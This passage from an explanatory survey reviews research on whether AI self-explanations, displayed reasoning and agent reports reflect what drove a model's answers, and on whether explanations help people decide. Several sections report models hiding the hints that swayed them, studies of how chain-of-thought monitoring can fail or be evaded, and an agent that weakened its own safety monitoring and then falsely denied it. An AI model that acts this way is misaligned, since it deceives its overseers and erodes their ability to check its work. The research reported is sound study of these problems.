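These researchers' models did so much better because of the tasks, not the wording of the request, which also asked for minimal changes. In one example, the model changes the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" and then classifies it as positive. Anyone who knows English could make that edit and expect nearly any classifier to change its verdict, without knowing where that classifier's boundary lies. The income task can't be solved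 this way, because you can't tell from common knowledge whether a particular model switches its answer at age 31 or 34.

A comparison of two closely related models supports this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B changed its verdict on 82% to 96% of film reviews, depending on the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B produced valid small changes for only 10% to 25% of the inputs in the three grids.

The two studies also measured different things and called both minimality. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained after the edit. They note that this doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have been enough. For example, changing "dull" to "engaging" might have made the review positive by itself, without the model's other edits.

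One prompt asked the model first to list the words responsible for its verdict, and then to change only those words. The edits stayed closer to the original and more often fell on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. But their validity tended to be lower, so a user who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

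A self-explanation may be useful even if it can't locate the boundary. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this using counterfactual simulation (described in the first section), with five other language models as observers. Each observer saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it.

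An increase from 70% to 79% correct is more impressive than it looks, because only 30 points were available to gain. The researchers therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In this example the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanation corrected the equivalent of 30% of the observers' errors. A gain of 1 means the observers predict perfectly with the explanation, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative figure means it misled them.

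The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Most of the related questions were real records that differed from the original in one or two features, such as a patient's age group and type of chest pain. Every model's explanations helped overall:

| Model explained | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation | Normalised gain |
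|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

These results are compatible with the failures on the grids. The researchers had sorted numbers into categories, so a patient's record would read "normal blood pressure" instead of a figure. An explanation that cites high blood pressure helps an observer predict the answer for a patient whose pressure is normal, even if it doesn't reveal the reading at which the answer would change. A model could describe fairly well which features affect its answer, and in which direction, and still be unable to locate the boundary.

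However, the gains don't show that the models were reporting on their own workings. A sensible explanation from any source might help, because sensible models tend to make similar judgements. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was consistent, which is some evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But the replacements kept about nine tenths of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had seen only the question and the answer.

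Without an explanation, the observers often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. The explanations made this mistake much less common, which accounts for part of the gain. The two strongest observers, which made the mistake least often, improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made wrong predictions. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the general rule it seemed to give had not determined its answer.

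Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30%, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations. A model's average gain is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its explanations on a particular subject.

### What people learned from the explanations

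In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as models. Their 28 participants saw a general-knowledge question with GPT-4's yes-or-no answer, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation in view. The instructions told them to predict what the model would answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

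Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of the extra confidence may come from answering a second time, but people still became much surer of predictions that had barely improved. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gains as modest, but also conclude that explanations help people understand model behaviour, which overstates a gain of two points.

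The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. The explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes they misled participants with a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

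Language models that took the same kind of test gained far more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess, since the models could also decide that they had too little information to infer an answer. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about the larger study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in which all the observers were models. The study shows that the explanations contain useful information, but people may not be able to extract it.

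### Training models to predict themselves

Training could reward models for describing themselves accurately, even if ordinary training doesn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score for each. The software adds a detail to the input and checks whether the model's decision changes. The explanation gets a good score if it mentions a detail that changed the decision or leaves out one that didn't. This directly rewards faithfulness, but only about details that someone thought to add.

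Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to answer questions about their internal values. In one task, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal values with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. They then trained a copy of the model to predict such results. In another task, the copy had to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a planted hint such as "Hint: B". The table gives the share of predictions about the model Qwen3-8B that were completely right:

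| What the explainer had to predict | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal values | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Effect of removing the hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Li and colleagues found that training greatly improved models' explanations, and that a copy of the model being explained learned better than a different model. The copy may have an advantage because its internal values resemble those of the original. When the researchers trained models to describe what particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B responded to, the slightly older Llama 3 8B did as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because training changes the copy, while the explanations describe the original.

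Training changes a model's behaviour, so a self-description learned at the start could soon be out of date. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on a fixed record of their earlier behaviour made predictions that matched their changed behaviour better than the record did.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a tougher test in *Would this change your answer?*, which studies odd behaviour that arises in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The original names suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. To collect thousands of such cases, a program used one model to look for unexpected responses and another to edit the prompt to find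 the cause.

The researchers then trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. But Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversation, did about as well. In a separate test, two small models each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as its own, so neither showed any sign of special self-knowledge. This finding conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, perhaps because their questions concerned internal values or a single kind of hint, while these cases had many different causes.

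Training the models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. Their explanations of unfamiliar cases helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A yes-or-no question about a particular edit is easier for a model to answer correctly than "why?", but the user has to think of the edit first, and can then usually just try it.

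### Showing a chatbot's picture of its user

Software can read a model's activations and display the results, instead of asking the model to explain itself. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype built for the open chatbot Llama 2 Chat 13B. TalkTuner shows the chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class beside the conversation, with a percentage for each.

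The figures come from probes, small models that learn to recognise patterns of activations. To train them, the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender and other traits were known. During a chat, the software adds the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's message, and the probe reads the activations at the last word of that sentence. On new conversations with imaginary users, the probes were right at least 94% of the time.

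A probe can detect information that has no effect on the chatbot's answers, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. They used 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and pushed the activations towards one kind of user or the other. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended users 93% to 100% of the time. In one disturbing case, the researchers set the user's social class to low, and the chatbot said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some.

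Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the estimates were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). An estimate that was wrong about the user could still accurately show how the chatbot represented that user. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

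Users could also set an attribute on the dashboard themselves and get a new answer. Nearly half of them found biased behaviour this way. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got only eight days after setting social class to low. Three got more detailed answers when they set gender to male. People liked the controls, although some felt uncomfortable seeing how the chatbot had classified them. The participants were nearly all students or researchers, and the study didn't measure whether the dashboard helped them notice wrong answers.

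Users probably learned more from the controls than from the display. "Female, 80%" doesn't show whether gender affected the answer, but users can find out by changing the setting and reading the new answer. Karvonen and colleagues found the same limit in three more advanced tools that turn activations into descriptions. The tools had helped researchers uncover hidden behaviour that others had deliberately trained into models, but they didn't help a strong language model predict how edits would change ordinary behaviour. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. The researchers had ruled out any tool that changes the activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the model had to predict, but a chatbot's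 user has no reason to accept that restriction.

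## What can a user learn from the reasoning an assistant displays?

A self-explanation comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced that answer. Many assistants now write a long text *before* they answer, where they break up the problem, try out approaches and check intermediate results. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a model trained to produce one is a reasoning model. Each word of the chain becomes part of the input from which the model generates the next word. If a model assessing the refused loan writes "debt is 40% of income, which is high", those words can make it more likely to answer "refuse".

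The reasoning has a better chance than a self-explanation of describing what drove the answer. But the network does a large calculation for every word it writes, and some of what influences the answer may never appear in the text. Users seldom see the whole text, because many products replace it with a summary or show nothing.

### What the leading assistants display

Anthropic doesn't give developers the full reasoning of its assistant, Claude. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, they can get a summary written by a different model. With recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, they receive the summary only if they ask for it. There is no summary when Claude skips the reasoning, as it does on some simple requests. A user who asks Claude to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

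OpenAI and Google give developers summaries of a model's reasoning only on request, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. GPT-5.5 may generate tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, but developers can obtain only the summary. Google notes that its summary may be empty if the model did little reasoning. Some other companies return the full text. Conklin and North's *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 as examples. Developers can also read the full reasoning of OpenAI's own gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

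These documents cover what companies send to developers. The companies' own chat apps may show something different, and a developer who receives a summary can hide it from users. OpenAI's and Google's guides cover GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, which are no longer their newest models.

AI companies give several reasons for hiding a model's full reasoning. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety instead. Google used to show the full reasoning but switched to summaries. When developers objected, a product manager replied that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, according to VentureBeat's *Google's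 Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that the full reasoning of several Claude models is about five times as long as the summary. The summary is easier to read, but a user can't tell what it leaves out. Suppose the full reasoning about a loan has forty sentences on income and debt and one that reads "the applicant lives in a poor area, so default is more likely". A summary that mentions only income and debt would represent most of the reasoning accurately but mislead anyone checking for discrimination.

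### Planting a hint

To find out whether reasoning reports what influenced an answer, researchers add an influence of their own. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a method of training models to reason more faithfully, scores the test like this:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
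4. Count the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges that the hint had an influence.

If a hint changes the model's answer on 50 of 200 questions and the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint on 10 of those 50, the model scores 20%. The other 150 questions don't count, because the hint did not change the answer. The questions in *CRoS* are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

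Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice and did not mention the pattern. Those models reasoned only because the prompt told them to, but models trained to reason also failed to mention most of the hints they used. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

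Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used 60 questions for each model, all of which it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The hint was a wrong answer placed in the data around the question and labelled as the answer. Since a model sometimes picks a wrong option without any hint, the researchers calculated:

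excess = share of questions on which the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share on which it picks the same option when there is no hint

The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was about average at mentioning them, while GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and failed to mention the largest share of those it followed. However, OpenAI normally returns only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have mentioned some hints in text the researchers never received.

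Training affects what a model writes about a hint. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model would often work out the right answer, notice that it conflicted with the hint, and write that it was giving in. After further training on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to build an argument for the hinted answer and present this as its own insight, so a reader would have no sign that the answer came from a hint.

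A low score in a hint test doesn't mean that everything else in the reasoning is false. A high score is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the kind of influence the researchers planted.

### Hard tasks and easy decisions

Following a planted answer takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything down. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that a model has to write out its intermediate steps, where a reader can follow them, if a task is too hard to solve without them, but that its reasoning may be only a justification if it can settle on an answer before it starts writing.

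They tested this with complex hints, which the model had to decode, for instance by working out an arithmetic expression that led to the wrong option. Their experiments used only Gemini models, but Dhoot and colleagues repeated them on all eleven models in their own study. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models, and GPT-5.5's fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning nearly always acknowledged them. OpenAI reports that when its testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring of its reasoning, the risk seemed largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

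These results support the argument but don't prove it. As Dhoot and colleagues point out, a model may be unable to decode a complex hint silently, or it may be less likely to follow a hint once it has to reason about it. The models also tended to mention complex hints that they could have decoded without writing anything. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. This is encouraging, but models that don't need to mention a hint in order to use it could stop doing so with different training.

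Whether a task needs written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models decoded a hint with and without written reasoning. Most models needed reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A more capable successor may therefore complete a task without writing out the reasoning that today's model needs.

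Even reasoning that a model needs can leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's symptoms, test results and personal details. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They then compared the model's answers with and without a particular detail, such as the patient's sex, and calculated:

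minimum share influenced = (correct rate with the detail − correct rate without it) / correct rate with the detail

If a model is right 50% of the time when it has a detail and 40% when it doesn't, the detail influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers and one clinical detail at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Sex can be a legitimate clue to thyroid disease, so the model could reasonably use it, but the reasoning should have included its influence.

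Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out its reasoning for only part of a task. For example, it might have to write out how it converts laboratory values into familiar units, yet take the patient's age into account in a single step that leaves no trace in the text. They expect an influence to appear reliably in the text only if the model needs many consecutive steps to process that influence itself. They tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, so the rates may differ for the leading assistants.

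A language model can make many everyday decisions, such as refusing a small loan or rejecting a job application, with little or no written reasoning, so any reasoning it displays may justify a decision it has already reached. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models went on reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. The influences people most want to rule out, such as an applicant's sex or surname, also take very little work to use. Displayed reasoning is useful for finding a mistake in a long calculation, but if it never mentions a surname, a user can't conclude that the surname played no part. Changing the surname and asking again in a new conversation would be a better test.

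### Do readers notice flawed reasoning?

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people spot errors in reasoning they can read in full. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had started with sound reasoning and edited a flaw into it in most cases. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

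| Flaw in the reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, probably because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. They were also the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But the hint tests found the same kind of gap, and readers would struggle to fill it.

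People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). When the reasoning was flawed, people who missed the flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost as high as the rating for sound reasoning, while those who noticed it gave 1.99. Agreement may make people read less carefully, or finding an error may make them disagree. The study can't show which explanation is right, and Park and colleagues don't claim that agreement reduces attention.

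The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. People reported an error in 40.5% of cases when it used phrases such as "without doubt", and in 47.0% when the wording was neutral, but they trusted both equally. These averages appear to include reasoning with no planted flaw, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms with the confident wording. People would probably notice even fewer errors in ordinary use, when nobody asks them whether there is one.

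Full reasoning can also be so long and repetitive that people give up on it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to divide reasoning into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and to summarise each one. Readers can open a phase to read the original text. The researchers showed 18 people reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few models that revealed all of it. Each person saw the reasoning for three problems, one as plain text, one as expandable blocks and one as a timeline.

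People understood the model's approach better with either of the new displays. Their descriptions of its strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred one of the new displays. Some were surprised by how much of the reasoning was checking, which made up 88% of the steps for one problem. One participant said the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase.

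The displays did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. Of 18 people, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. There was almost no room for improvement, since the problems were easy enough to solve unaided. One was to find how many hair clips someone sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A fairer test would use problems that readers can't solve themselves and include more wrong answers.

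### Checking the answer against its sources

A reader can also ignore the reasoning and check the answer against outside evidence, which works even if the reasoning is unfaithful. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for questions about scientific papers that splits an assistant's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. The interface also flags unsupported claims and lists claims in the papers that the answer omits.

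They tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to the sources for the other. To measure reliance, the researchers compared the edited text with the draft, ignoring minor words:

reliance = 1 − (number of word changes / number of words in the longer version)

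A score of 1 means that the participant left the draft as it was.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered people's trust in the model, but there was no statistically significant difference in their confidence or in how much of its text they kept. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface may have taken attention away from editing, since participants were aiming to finish each task in about 20 minutes. Busy people at work would face a similar trade-off. Extra detail can even discourage checking, as it did when Villavicencio and colleagues displayed a confidence figure for each step of an argument.

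The reliance measure is also a poor guide to the quality of the edits. Someone who corrected one false figure in a 300-word draft would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing, while someone who rewrote accurate sentences in a different style would appear much more cautious. So although lower trust didn't lead to more rewriting in the study, PaperTrail may still have helped people fix the sentences that mattered.

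### What an agent reports and what it did

An assistant working as an agent may run hundreds of commands, edit files and send messages before it reports back, so its user needs to know what it did as well as why. Like any self-explanation, the final report is newly generated text, and it can be incomplete or wrong about simple facts. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, an Italian-language guide for developers, warns that the last message may cover only the final step of a task. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of an agent that weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

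Anthropic also lets developers display short notes that some Claude models write between actions. These notes help a user follow a long task as it happens, but they too are the model's own account of what it is doing.

Software can record actions much more reliably than reasons. When an agent needs to open a file or send an email, it usually writes a request that the software around the model carries out. That software can log the request, the time and the result without relying on the model's description of them. Conklin and North want interfaces to label tool results and generated rationales separately, because a tool result is evidence about an action and a rationale is only a statement of an approach.

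Suppose a lender's agent reviews 200 loan applications and reports that it confirmed every applicant's job with the employer. If the log records enquiries about only 140 of them, the report is false for the other 60, however convincing the agent's reasoning looks. The lender can establish this without understanding the model, provided the log covers every way the agent can contact an employer and the agent can't alter it.

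The log also can't show whether an employer's reply affected the decision. The lender could test this by changing the reply in a copy of the application and having the agent review it again.

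## When does showing an explanation improve people's decisions?

A person and an AI that make different mistakes could in principle do better together than either alone. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 cases right, and at least one of them is right on every case. Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would get all 100 right. If both fail on the same 20 cases, choosing between their answers can't raise the score above 80. Researchers use the terms complementary performance and synergy for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Many hope explanations will produce such results by showing people when to follow the AI and when to overrule it.

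In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found no clear case in earlier experiments with explanations where people helped by an AI were more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Results like these don't show that explanations help people catch an AI's errors, because people could also have improved by copying the AI more often.

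### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

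Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, such as highlighted words that made a review seem positive. Others saw explanations for the AI's top two answers. An "adaptive" version explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. This looked promising for exposing mistakes, because the AI's confidence was low for seven of its eight errors on each set of reviews.

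People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence figure were right on 89% of the beer reviews, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks, so complementary performance is possible. But none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy further. For example, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave an accuracy of 88% on the beer reviews. Explanations prepared by a person did no better.

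The overall change was small because two effects nearly cancelled out. Explaining only the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people then did worse when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious and made people more cautious. Explaining both answers made people more sceptical of low-confidence advice, but they also had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

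A later experiment with a language model had a similar result. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 80% of the cases. When it was wrong, people who saw only its verdict agreed with it about 71% of the time, and people who also saw written reasons agreed about 77% of the time. The reasons did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and they raised the average time per case from roughly 6 seconds to 11. People without the AI got about 53% of the cases GPT-4 misjudged wrong too, so much of this agreement is overreliance only in the broad sense of accepting a wrong verdict, whether or not the AI caused the mistake.

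### The average of hundreds of results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone, using a measure called Hedges' g:

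g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / typical spread of the scores

The full formula also corrects for small samples. The pooled estimate was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around their average, a g of −0.23 means that people and AI together did 2.3 points worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64).

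Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Together they did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same interface for both tasks, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

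Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. The advice to pay less attention to explanations goes further than the evidence. An average over many kinds of explanation can be close to zero even if some help and others do harm, and they acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect effects that depend on a combination of factors.

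One such factor may be feedback on whether people's answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rested on 24 results. People may need feedback to learn what a reliable explanation looks like. But none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their explanations still added no benefit over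 the confidence figure.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents update as new papers appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself.

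In this newer analysis, AI with explanations was associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but the comparison is with people who had no AI, so the advice itself could account for part of the difference. Studies that provided explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

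### Is it worth checking the answer?

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If so, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easier. Suppose someone earns 10 cents for each correct answer, and the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking catches every error, it earns them an extra 2 cents per case on average. If a check takes a minute and they value that minute at 5 cents, they are better off accepting the AI's answer unchecked. If an explanation shortens the check to 15 seconds, the time is worth only 1.25 cents to them, so checking is worthwhile. If the AI were wrong only one time in twenty, checking would earn an extra half a cent on average, and even the 15-second check wouldn't be worthwhile.

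The weighing need not be deliberate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as usually unintentional, but also suggests that people skip proper checks when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports behaviour that fits this account. Its 283 participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, then saw an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and answered again. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the second step. When the AI agreed with their first answer, and an explanation had less to offer them, they took a little over half as long as when it disagreed. To test whether people were reading, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation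 telling them to choose the wrong option, and 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first answers to 72.3% on their second, just short of the AI's own 73%.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets the user verify the answer. Suppose a program's answer is that a maze has a way out on the left. If the program draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A heatmap of the parts of the maze that influenced the program would not let them verify the answer, even if it were perfectly faithful. Highlighted words in a review have the same weakness, because they show what influenced the AI but not whether the rest of the review contradicts those words.

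### How much could an ideal reader gain?

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) start with the decision instead of the explanation. They calculate how well a decision would turn out for an ideal reader who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each outcome and always takes the best action. No real reader with the same evidence can do better on average.

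Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores 0.5 in either case. The following figures are made up to show how the method works. Of 100 patients, 40 have the disease. Fifty patients have a shadow on their scan, and 35 of them have the disease, compared with 5 of the other 50. A heatmap lights up on all 50 scans with a shadow and on 10 others, one of which is from a patient with the disease. Without the heatmap, doctors order biopsies for 50 patients, of whom 29 have the disease.

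| What the ideal reader has | Best action | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that 40 of 100 are ill | No biopsies | 50 |
| The doctors' decisions | Follow them | 29 + 25 = 54 |
| The heatmap | Biopsy the 60 patients whose heatmap lights up | 36 + 20 = 56 |
| The scan | Biopsy the 50 patients with a shadow | 35 + 25 = 60 |
| The scan and the heatmap | Biopsy the 50 patients with a shadow | 35 + 25 = 60 |

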